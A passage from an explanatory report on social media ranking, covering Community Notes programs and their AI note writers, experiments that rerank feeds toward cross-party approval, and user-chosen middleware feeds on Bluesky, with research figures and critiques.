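| | AI notes | Human notes |
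|---|---|---|
| Displayed, all notes (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, same set of posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings (Li and Bakker) | 22 | 51 |
| Favorable ratings that praised the sources (Li and Bakker) | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary (Li and Bakker) | 36.6% | 25.7% |

AI writers do well in R Street's comparison partly because they work only on posts that users have already flagged, whereas people can write about any post. When Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts, the AI notes usually came later because the AI writer had to wait for those flags. The AI notes therefore collected fewer ratings, and the scoring formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. When the researchers counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher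 than the human notes, 0.21 to 0.18.

On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters each scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The Community Notes formula rewards agreement between the two sides, so much of the extra approval from the left would not help a note get displayed. Raters called AI notes unnecessary more often than human ones, partly because the AI sometimes treated jokes and opinions as factual claims.

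The developers of X's own AI note writer trained one of its models on earlier notes and ratings, so it learns what raters will approve, which may differ from what is accurate. Coleman had wanted readers to understand that notes were written by "the people, not by the company". X now writes most of them, although its AI writer must follow the same public rules as everyone else's. In May, Indicator also warned that AI writers favored certain languages and topics. Coleman replied that the growing number of these notes showed that people "clearly value" them.

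### Meta's version

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, using X's open-source algorithm. Contributors must be over 18, have an account more than six months old, and include a link in every note. Meta told the Oversight Board that, unlike X, it did not plan to accept notes from AI writers, though people may use AI to help write their own.

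By September 2026, Meta's American program had more than 1.4 million contributors and had published over 50,000 of their notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. In July 2026, 200 million people saw at least one note. Meta said in September 2025 that it published about 6 percent of proposed notes. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that it published an average of 240 notes a day in the fall of 2026.

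Meta says this is twice the daily volume of its former American fact-checking program. Mündges instead compares it with the European Union, where Meta applied fact-checking labels to more than 49 million items in 2025. The two figures probably measure different things. Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label onto duplicates of the same claim, but volunteers must write and approve a separate note for each post. If Meta had counted the duplicates, its American program would almost certainly have applied far more than 120 labels a day.

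Volunteers also choose different posts than professional fact-checkers do. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that since April 2025, only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau fact-checked have received a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's program was newer and needed time. The figures show that notes have not replaced most of the professionals' work on Instagram, but they don't measure how many false posts each program catches overall.

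In the month before the November 2026 elections, about a quarter of Meta's 6,519 published notes were about American politics. Some corrected politicians, which Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to do. Many others gave opinions or unnecessary context, according to Mantzarlis.

There is no good evidence of how Meta's notes affect the posts they appear on. The company told the Oversight Board that it would publish data comparable to X's, but in November its public page showed only about 40 notes from the previous day. Researchers need the notes' ratings and histories to repeat the studies done on X.

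Meta began testing the program in 16 Latin American countries in September. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the notes were not visible to the public at first and that professional fact-checking continued, though Meta suggested that this work could end. Mündges points out that the company has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

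The Oversight Board had advised Meta to leave countries with repressive governments out of the initial expansion until it could show that contributors' identities were safe. The test includes Nicaragua and Venezuela. An expert also told the board that if contributors in a country disagreed mainly about a soccer star, the algorithm might learn to bridge that division instead of the political one.

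### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok launched its version of Community Notes, Footnotes, in the United States in July 2025. According to TikTok (2025), nearly 80,000 users had qualified as contributors by then, and Footnotes also uses bridging to choose which notes to display. Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes* reports that the company kept its professional fact-checkers. Footnotes was still operating in May 2026, but TikTok does not appear to have published later figures or any measurement of the program's effects.

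Miller and colleagues also list YouTube among the companies that have adopted the approach. YouTube has not released enough information about its version to show how widely it operated in late 2026 or whether it changed what people believed or shared.

### Why companies kept it

Companies have been much slower to use bridging to order whole feeds. One likely reason is that Community Notes affects too few posts to reduce engagement much, while reordering a whole feed could. R Street's figures imply that X displayed about 200 new notes a day in the seven months to March 2026. Even if each note halved the later reposts of its post, X's total engagement would hardly fall. By contrast, Facebook's stronger "bad for the world" demotion reduced sessions.

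Notes also do not change the value function. Under Meta's fact-checking program, a "false" rating reduced a post's reach, but a note does not affect the post's distribution or its author's earnings. Meta presents this as a way to add context without punishing anyone. It also means that Meta loses only the engagement that users withhold after reading the note.

Community Notes moves contested judgments from the company to its users, which may attract platforms more than the low cost of volunteers does. Coleman says that many people did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading, however fast or thorough its decisions were. R Street estimates that professional fact-checkers would have charged between $577,000 and $3.4 million for the work that AI writers did on X in seven months, but either sum would be minor for Meta.

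Critics think the companies used the program as cover for cutting paid moderation. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Elon Musk laid off many of the Twitter staff responsible for fact-checking before turning to Community Notes. Mantzarlis calls Meta's decision to drop its fact-checkers "a sop to the Trump administration". He and the researcher Renée DiResta told the Oversight Board that contributors do unpaid "data labor" for the platforms.

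Meta replies in *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that notes are "separate from, and not a replacement for" its content moderation, and that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections. This answers the charge that notes replaced its rules on removing posts, but not the complaint about fact-checkers, whose work Meta did replace with notes in the United States. Outside the United States, Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers for 2026 but reduced their funding, according to media reports cited by the Oversight Board.

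## Reranking whole feeds toward constructive and cross-party content

Community Notes uses bridging to select short corrections. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) proposes using it to rank whole feeds. Since then, X has tried labeling posts that people with different views like, and academics have reranked the feeds of more than 10,000 volunteers to test whether a less divisive ranking changes how people feel about their political opponents.

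### The proposal

Ovadya and Thorburn argue that engagement-based ranking gives politicians and publishers a reason to be divisive, because attention can bring money and power. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center likens this to a centrifugal force and proposes bridging as an opposing force.

The goal, as Ovadya and Thorburn define it, is more "mutual understanding and trust across divides", with room for productive conflict as well as cooperation. A platform can pursue this to any degree. Suppose its value function is

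Score = predicted engagement + w·(predicted bridging)

A higher w gives engagement less influence on the order. Ovadya and Thorburn treat how much the two goals conflict in practice as an open question.

Nobody can observe directly whether a post has increased mutual understanding, so a platform needs something else to measure. Researchers have used or suggested three substitutes:

- Approval from both sides means counting the likes or ratings of people who usually disagree. The platform has to estimate who those people are, and a new post has no reactions to count.
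- Language classifiers are models trained on human ratings to detect qualities such as compassion, reasoning or insults. They can score a post as soon as it appears, but they measure its style and not how either side receives it.
- A general-purpose language model can estimate how an average Democrat and an average Republican would react to a post. This also works immediately, but the estimates may reflect stereotypes of both groups.

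Simply showing people more posts from the other side is a different idea, and Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that it works. They cite research suggesting that indiscriminate exposure to opponents can make relations worse. They also acknowledge limited evidence that approval from both sides is a valid measure of bridging.

### Trials at Facebook and X

Facebook tested the approval method on comments, according to internal documents that Haugen leaked. Thorburn and Ovadya write in Nieman Lab that Facebook found comments with favorable reactions from a varied audience tended to be better, and that users were much less likely to report them as hateful, bullying or an incitement to violence. This supports using such approval as a sign of quality. Part of the result is unsurprising, though, because a comment that says only "congratulations" will please both sides and offend nobody without helping them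 understand each other.

In June 2025 X began asking Community Notes contributors what they thought of posts chosen partly by their early likes. X started with a very small group in the United States and used data from the program to find people with a range of viewpoints, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Contributors could answer that a post made a meaningful point, was funny or didn't interest them, as Engadget's *X tests... centrism* reports. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like.

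The ratings did not affect how many people saw a post, though X said they might eventually help "spotlight" some posts, according to Social Media Today. On July 24, X began labeling posts with sufficiently good ratings to say that people from different perspectives seemed to like them, according to an announcement quoted in The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*. Only pilot participants could see the label, according to a Mashable article reposted by CCStartup. As of December 2026, X does not appear to have published any results or shown the labels to everyone.

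No large platform is known to order its main feed by approval across political groups. X describes the ranking score in its 2026 code as a weighted combination of engagement predictions. Researchers have therefore had to test other rankings by reordering feeds themselves, using browser extensions that intercept posts before the user sees them.

### Moving partisan hostility up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X in the summer of 2024. Science published the final version in 2025. Their extension sent the posts in each volunteer's "For you" feed to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight themes:

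- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisanship
- social distrust
- social distance from the other side
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

The researchers classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. About a third of the political posts met this standard, and these made up 10.6 percent of everything participants viewed.

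The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. The researchers then ran two experiments for a week, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

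Afterward, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. The margins of error are wide, at about 0.2 to 4.1 points for the first result and 0.2 to 4.8 for the second. But the differences were in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

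Less hostility also made people less angry (by 5.1 points out of 100) and less sad (by 3.7 points) while they were using the feed. Both effects had faded by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the warmer feelings toward opponents lasted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean that a week of reranking reverses three years of polarization.

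Reports of the effect on engagement differ. The preprint found no significant change in sessions, time on X, reposts or likes. In the version in Science, participants with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they saw fewer posts but engaged with them at slightly higher rates. A company would care more about the lost time, since a higher rate of likes on fewer posts can still mean fewer likes and fewer advertisements.

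### Five rankers

Piccardi and colleagues demoted bad posts but did not promote good ones. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested both demotion and promotion on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 presidential election. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms and chose three entries with the help of expert judges. They added two algorithms of their own that used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped pay for the study.

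Uprank Bridging moves posts and comments up if Jigsaw's classifiers detect qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. It doesn't add or remove anything, but it shifted items by about 30 percent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for negative qualities. Its weights follow the formula

Score = bridging − ½·persuasion − ½·toxicity

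where "persuasion" covers rhetoric such as moral outrage and scapegoating. Suppose a moving personal story ends by blaming the other party for everything, and scores 0.7 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. A plainer post scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging would put the story first, 0.7 to 0.5. With the subtractions, the plainer post wins by 0.4 to 0.2.

Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of a feed's posts with posts that contradict what people expect of liberals or conservatives. Examples in the instructions include a well-known liberal expressing skepticism about immigration and the fact that Texas produces more solar energy than California. The language model GPT-4o selected these posts from a list of sources and filtered out those that were conspiratorial, very pessimistic or designed to provoke outrage.

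The Diverse Approval ranker replaced posts about politics and social issues with other posts on those subjects that were expected to appeal to both parties. A smaller language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. To be eligible, a post needed at least a 3 for both, and its final score was the lower of the two numbers. The ranker used these estimates instead of approval from actual members of either party, and the researchers did not systematically check them against real people's opinions.

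Add News inserts articles from 95 outlets that two rating services consider reliable. A quarter of the selection comes from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from centrist ones. The software matches articles to subjects the user has been reading about and limits inserted articles to 15 percent of the feed.

### Effects on polarization and experience

Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order. Their index of affective polarization combined how much more warmly people felt toward their own party than the other party with how much more comfortable they were having friends from their own party. The researchers also asked four questions about recent experiences on each platform, including whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen content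 that was "bad for the world".

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A negative number is an improvement for polarization but a decline for experience. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| | Polarization | Experience on the platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
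| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The combined effect on polarization is very small, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On the 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to about 0.05 standard deviations.

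All five estimates point toward less polarization, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that many kinds of change might work. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they compared every ranker with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized for an unrelated reason, all five rankers would look better. The study also can't show which ranker is best, since the differences between them are within the margin of error.

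The paper compares the 1.5 points from its larger study with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2.1 points are the increase in warmth toward opponents. Part of the 1.5 points comes from people becoming cooler toward their own party, so warmth toward opponents rose by less than 1.5 points. A smaller effect is plausible, since the extension could not alter the feeds people saw on their phones.

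General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. The well-being result is precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. The news knowledge result is less precise and comes from a quiz of only five headlines per survey. The designers of Add News intended it to improve people's scores, so it is still surprising that it did not.

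The rankers also made people's experience slightly worse, and this effect was larger than the reduction in polarization. Most of the decline came from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may dislike news that contradicts their views, or may miss posts from accounts they follow. Missing posts can't be the whole explanation, because Add News removed nothing and Diverse Approval replaced political posts with little effect on experience. In its own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team notes that it had not really tested the rankers on users and refined them first, as a company presumably would.

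Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic has the best combination of results. It reduced polarization about as much as Add News, with no significant loss in experience. It also needs no outside supply of posts, so it would be easier for a platform to adopt.

### The claim about engagement

The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". With all five rankers combined, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If the three figures cover the same people, their total time fell by 0.25 minutes (15 seconds) a day.

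Companies care about losses even smaller than these. For someone who spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook at a computer, 0.37 minutes is 1.2 percent. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos reduced watch time by 0.5 percent at first, and Facebook's engineers gave up a stronger "bad for the world" demotion because it reduced sessions. A team at Facebook with a rule against such losses would probably have rejected most of these rankers.

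The researchers say they don't know what caused the gain on X. X's ranking may serve its own business badly, so that a different order could both please users and increase their use. Or people may have switched sites, since the extension changed all three platforms at once and someone who found Facebook duller might have opened X instead. In that case, X could not count on the same gain if it changed only its own feed. The effect also depended on the ranker, because Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X.

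The study measured only time spent on a computer. All participants said they did at least 30 percent of their social media use there, but many also had phones, where their feeds stayed the same. A person who disliked the new order could have switched to the phone, and the extension would have recorded this as lost time even though the company had lost none. Someone who switched from phone to computer would have appeared as a gain.

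Time spent is also an imperfect guide to revenue. The extension did not move advertisements, but the reported results do not include how many people saw or clicked on them. A software fault made the early counts of posts viewed on Facebook unreliable, which spoiled the planned measure of engagement per post.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the research extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The rankers started at least two weeks after a person signed up, so those who left in the first week were not reacting to a rearranged feed. People in the treatment and control groups were about equally likely to complete the later surveys. The comparison between the groups is therefore fair, but people willing to keep a research extension may be more patient than the average user.

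Elsewhere the paper says more carefully that bridging does not "necessarily" conflict with a business built on engagement. The evidence supports this claim for X on desktop computers. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, and nobody has shown whether that loss would fade, as YouTube's did, or grow.

### Would a platform see more?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on polarization if a company adopted one of these rankings. A company could change feeds on phones, where people mostly use social media. Users who became less hostile might share fewer hostile posts. Writers might also adapt, since a politician who loses reach by attacking opponents has a reason to post differently.

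The argument about phones is straightforward, but by the same reasoning any loss of time could grow too. Facebook's 2018 change supports the argument about writers, because publishers and parties adapted to the new formula by posting angrier material. But people can adapt to a measure without serving its purpose. The researchers dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance after finding that it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it, writers could have gained reach by padding their posts.

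The team also emphasizes that a ranking can run indefinitely. Single interventions, such as a conversation with an opponent, reduce polarization by 5.4 points on average, but the effects wear off. The project's summary calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", which goes beyond the evidence. The study's six months include the period before the rankers started. By the final survey in January 2025, two rankers had been running for about four months and the other three for about three, or slightly less on Facebook. The published effect also includes answers from just before the election, when those three had been running for only a few weeks, so it may understate an effect that builds slowly or overstate one that fades.

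### Does bridging favor the bland?

A feed that rewards agreement may fill up with material nobody objects to. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues tested this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using data about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial subjects. The work carries some weight because Thorburn helped write the original proposal.

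An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose that 20 percent of liberals and 19 percent of conservatives like a puppy video, 9 and 8 percent like a careful article about abortion, and 25 and 1 percent like an attack on abortion's opponents. If each item's score is the lower of its two percentages, the puppy video scores 19, the article 8 and the attack 1. The article ranks above the attack, as intended, but if there are enough puppy videos, nobody will see the article or the attack.

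The researchers suggest applying bridging separately within each topic. The article would then compete only with other posts about abortion, and the platform would use some other method to decide how much of the feed that topic gets. Diverse Approval did something similar when it replaced political posts with other political posts and kept at least 15 percent of the feed political.

Ranking within topics would not help people whose views are unpopular on both sides. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* warns that ranking by approval from both left and right could favor politically moderate comments. Challenging Stereotypes explicitly favored moderate posts by excluding those near either end of a seven-point political scale. A movement demanding a change most people still oppose would do badly under either rule, even if its arguments later prevailed.

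Classifiers can introduce a different bias. The same paper cites research in which civility classifiers were more likely to flag comments written in African American English or about encounters with racism. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic relies on similar classifiers, so a platform would need to check whose posts it demotes before using it.

Ovadya and Thorburn reply that the aim of bridging is for people to keep disagreeing, but with more understanding and less contempt. This answers the objection to the goal better than the objection to the measurements. An angry but accurate account of an injustice might improve understanding and still get little approval from one side. A platform that ranks by cross-group approval would demote it, whatever its designers intended.

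### A political choice

Lowering polarization is a political aim. Some people believe their opponents deserve hostility, or that warmer feelings would weaken a necessary fight. Two of the eight themes Piccardi and colleagues used, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic candidates, also require judgments that one party may reject. A post had to express four themes before the extension moved it, which limits the influence of any one theme.

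Supporters can reply that engagement-based ranking also has political effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm shifted some users' opinions in a conservative direction, so leaving the ranking alone is not neutral. But that doesn't establish that a company should try to change how its users feel about a party. Stray and colleagues accept that this is a serious question and say they want to make conflict constructive, not to impose consensus.

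Scholars also disagree about how much affective polarization matters. Some link it to political violence and weaker support for democracy, while others find little evidence of either connection. In the larger experiment, polarization fell slightly but support for partisan violence did not. A platform that wants to prevent violence might do better to demote posts that endorse it. This would also be easier to defend than trying to change how people feel about each other.

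A company that adopted such a ranking would have to decide how much to tell users. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Participants had agreed to take part and knew that the extension might change their feeds, but ordinary users might never learn that a platform had adopted a new goal for them.

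## Feeds that users choose: middleware and Bluesky

In nearly every case so far, a company or a research team decided how to rank people's feeds. Another approach lets users choose who ranks their feeds. It depends on middleware, third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content for users who choose it. Middleware for feeds was mostly a proposal until 2023, when Bluesky, a social network resembling X, began letting anyone build a feed and offer it to others.

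### Separating hosting from ranking

The best-known version of the proposal came from a Stanford University group that began meeting in January 2020 to study the power of large platforms, according to the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. The group, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, pointed out that companies such as Facebook do two separate jobs: they store and deliver posts, and they decide which posts each user sees. It proposed that the platforms keep the first job and open the second to competing companies.

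In *The Future of Platform Power*, Keller (2021) gives examples of what users might then choose: a YouTube ranking from a racial justice group, a news organization's fact-checks added to Google News, or a child-friendly version of Facebook from Disney.

Fukuyama worried mainly about political power. In an interview with ProMarket (2020), he said that people who liked Twitter's decisions under its chief executive at the time might feel differently if a conservative media empire bought the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter two years later. In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, Fukuyama (2021) argues that four other remedies are inadequate: breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users move their data, and limiting how platforms use data.

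The working group at first left open how much control middleware should have. The options ranged from replacing the platform's whole interface, which would leave the company as a "dumb pipe" for posts, to only adding labels. In a July 2021 reply to critics, also titled *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama concluded that only the lighter version was politically feasible. His example was NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rates the credibility of news sites. This was a large concession, because labels don't change the order of the feed.

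### Objections and replies

Keller supports middleware but describes several obstacles, and the hardest is the privacy of friends' data. A user can let a middleware company see their own account, but a feed consists mostly of other people's posts. In data that Keller cites, the average Facebook user had 328 friends, and only about 54 of them had public statuses. Fukuyama would keep private posts away from middleware companies. This would protect the friends, but the companies could then rank only a fraction of the posts that Facebook can.

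Giving middleware companies access to all of a user's data, including data about friends, would repeat an earlier mistake. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2025) describes how a personality quiz used Facebook's access for outside developers to collect information on 87 million people. The quiz's creator passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Asking each of a user's friends for consent would avoid this, but people might get constant requests from companies they had never heard of.

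Ranking and moderation also cost money. Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, which small companies could not afford. Keller suggests a shared database of basic facts, so that ten companies don't each have to pay to translate the same song. But if the database also contained the big platforms' judgments, smaller companies might copy those judgments. In the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association hoped that churches, charities and others would publish lists of websites to block or allow. It offered them no way to earn money, and they never took part.

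Fukuyama proposes a law that would make platforms open their systems and share advertising revenue. Platforms would still moderate pornography, graphic violence and other nonpolitical material. He told ProMarket that without such a law, people would probably pay something for middleware, but not enough to support many companies. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), he acknowledged that NewsGuard seemed to be the only product of its kind, perhaps because too few people wanted one.

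Critics also expect people to choose rankings that confirm what they already believe. When ProMarket asked whether followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory would pick a QAnon filter, Fukuyama said this was likely. But he argued that people have a right to hear what they want, and that the greater danger is a platform spreading a conspiracy theory to tens of millions of people who never asked for it. This is a reasonable defense if the aim is to limit corporate power, but it offers little to anyone who wants feeds to reduce hostility between groups. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) lists polarization, harassment and echo chambers among the risks. Its contributors include Fukuyama, as well as Ovadya, Thorburn and Stray, who have worked on bridging.

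### How a Bluesky feed works

Bluesky avoids most of the problem with friends' data because its posts are public. As of January 2026 it did not offer private accounts, according to TechBriefly (2026). If it adds them, it will have to decide whether feed builders may see those accounts' posts.

Bluesky's *Custom Feeds*, a guide for developers, describes the procedure:

1. The builder's server connects to a public stream of everything people publish on the network and saves whatever the feed might need.
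2. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends the builder's server a request.
3. The server applies its own rule and returns an ordered list of post identifiers, which are short codes that each refer to one post.
4. Bluesky looks up the text, pictures, author and number of likes for each post and displays them in the app.

The feed appears to the user as another tab that they can open with a swipe. The request includes the user's identifier, so a builder can give each person a different list. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed that recommends academic papers, notes that Bluesky places no constraints on the list a builder returns.

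Consider an invented feed for triathletes. The builder's server keeps every post that contains the word "triathlon" and gives it a score of

Score = likes × (1/2)^(age in hours / h)

where h is the half-life, the time after which each like counts half as much. The table shows how four posts would score with two different half-lives:

| | Likes | Age | Score, h = 6 | Score, h = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
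| Race result | 256 | 24 hours | 16 | 128 |
| Finish-line photo | 80 | 12 hours | 20 | 57 |
| Training question | 48 | 6 hours | 24 | 40 |
| New race announced | 10 | 2 hours | 8 | 9 |

With a half-life of 6 hours, the training question comes first and the day-old race result comes third. With a half-life of 24 hours, the order is the same as ranking by likes alone. The builder chooses the half-life, and another builder who prefers fresher posts can offer a competing feed.

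A feed's rule for including posts matters as much as how it scores them. *Building a Custom Bluesky Feed, Part 1*, from longform.social, describes building a feed of posts containing "triathlon" or "swimbikerun", which picked up a lot of noise and still missed many relevant posts. Such a feed would include a complaint about "a triathlon of meetings" but miss a runner's description of a race that used neither word.

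### How many people use them

Bluesky reported more than 43 million users in March 2026. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data in January 2026 on 88,302 custom feeds created by 41,955 people. Bluesky doesn't publish how many users have pinned each feed, so they counted users who had "liked" a feed as its subscribers.

By this measure, 44 percent of the feeds had no subscribers at all. The rest had a median of 3:

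| Subscribers | Share of feeds with at least one subscriber |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 77.0% |
| 11–100 | 20.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% (121 feeds) |

The largest feed had 50,757 likes. These figures probably understate readership, because people can use a feed without liking it, but they show that a few feeds attract much of the audience.

Many of the small feeds may be useful to the people who made them, even when they fail as products because no one else reads them. Several creators told Zhou and colleagues that they had built feeds for themselves and only later realized that others could use them.

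Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 24 creators and the developers of two popular feed-building tools. They distinguish between creators who want to deliver useful posts, such as news from selected outlets, and those who want to build a community around a hobby, profession or fandom. Creators who want to deliver useful posts often set up a feed and leave it alone, while community builders may welcome newcomers and settle disputes. One creator had sent thousands of messages to people who posted about a fandom, explaining how feeds worked.

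Feeds whose creators had recently posted in them received a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies per post, compared with fewer than 2 for other feeds. Active creators may attract participation, but people may also be more likely to post in a feed that is already busy.

### Who pays

Most creators rely on free or inexpensive tools. In 2024 one such tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85 percent of all custom feeds. Only three of the creators interviewed had built their own systems.

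Another tool, Graze, runs a marketplace where advertisers can buy space in a feed at a price the feed's creator sets. The creator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year this way and gave about half to projects that support the network. Ads made up about 2 percent of the feed, and the creator labeled each one with a hashtag that users could mute. If one of the largest feeds earns this little, few creators can expect to make a living from advertising. Another creator pointed out that people can easily copy a simple keyword feed and offer it without ads.

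Donations have also fallen short. About 150 sponsors used to cover most of the server costs of one widely used tool, but the costs rose sharply when Bluesky grew around the US elections. A $1,000 grant from Bluesky had paid for a couple of months.

Bluesky also gave $1,000 to Blacksky, a group of feeds, moderation tools and other services for Black users. It had set aside $10,000 for the first round of these grants, and it stopped taking applications in 2025. In April of that year, Bluesky raised $100 million from investors. Keller's question of how everyone will get paid therefore still has no good answer, and most feeds depend on volunteers.

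The technical obstacle has turned out to be smaller. Willison (2026) reports in *Serving the For You feed* that a developer known as spacecowboy uses a gaming computer in a living room to run For You, a personalized feed with some 72,000 users. In a post with the same title, spacecowboy calculates that this computer could in theory serve about 2.1 million people, which is more than the total number of active Bluesky users. One person with modest equipment can evidently rank posts for a network of Bluesky's size, although Facebook is vastly larger and For You leaves storage and basic moderation to others.

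### How many leave the default

Bluesky does not appear to have published the share of its users who rely on feeds other than its own. As a rough indication, the For You feed has 72,000 users, equal to about 7 percent of the roughly 1 million people who like something on Bluesky each day. The real share could be higher or lower, because the 72,000 may not all use the feed every day and some people never like posts. Many users also pin other feeds, but they may still use the default, since a gardening feed adds to the news from their friends without replacing it.

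Large platforms report similarly low use of their controls. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at most a few percent of users changed anything about their ranking beyond whom they followed. On Twitter in 2022, between 1 and 10 percent of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. The share was higher in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, but the participants were active users who had agreed to join a study.

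Low use doesn't prove that people are happy with the default. In Instagram's trial of hidden like counts, much depended on which setting people started with. According to internal Meta documents from 2022, young users rarely changed their settings, and some found it "overwhelming" to try to adjust their notifications. One platform at the workshop had increased participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find.

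Bluesky could do more to help people discover feeds, and seven of the 24 creators told Zhou and colleagues that it should. One complained that new users who open the "Feeds" tab see the same popular feeds as two years earlier, all in English. In its plans for 2026, the company prioritized improving Discover, its own algorithmic feed. In *What's Next at Bluesky*, Benzer (2026) also promised more investment in "the things that make Bluesky different", and custom feeds are one of the clearest differences. But improving Discover, the default, gives people less reason to look for other feeds.

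### Instructions in plain language

Most people find it difficult to write the rule for a feed. One creator had a filter that worked but admitted to not being sure why, and so changed it as little as possible. Bluesky has developed an app, Attie, that lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary words. According to a TechCrunch article quoted in *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, Attie can also draw on what a user has posted and liked, because Bluesky's data are open to other apps. As of September 2026, Attie was still in testing and separate from the main app.

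Researchers have built several prototypes. Bonsai lets people create a personal feed from a written description. Compass keeps the platform's own ranking and adds small corrections as the user's interests change. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* found that people said they preferred interview-based feeds, but this does not show which feed they would keep using.

Large companies have added similar controls. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows users the subjects its software has inferred they like in Reels and lets them type in others. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, people can write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" to ask to see more or less of something for the next three days. Musk said in 2025 that X users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok. Neither Meta nor X appears to have published data on how such requests affect satisfaction or retention.

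Participants at the 2024 workshop hoped such assistants would overcome the low use of controls, because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed menu. They also recognized that if few people will press a button, even fewer may write a sentence. Zhou and colleagues add that people often open a feed for entertainment and may not know exactly what they want from it.

### Choosing a ranker or instructing one

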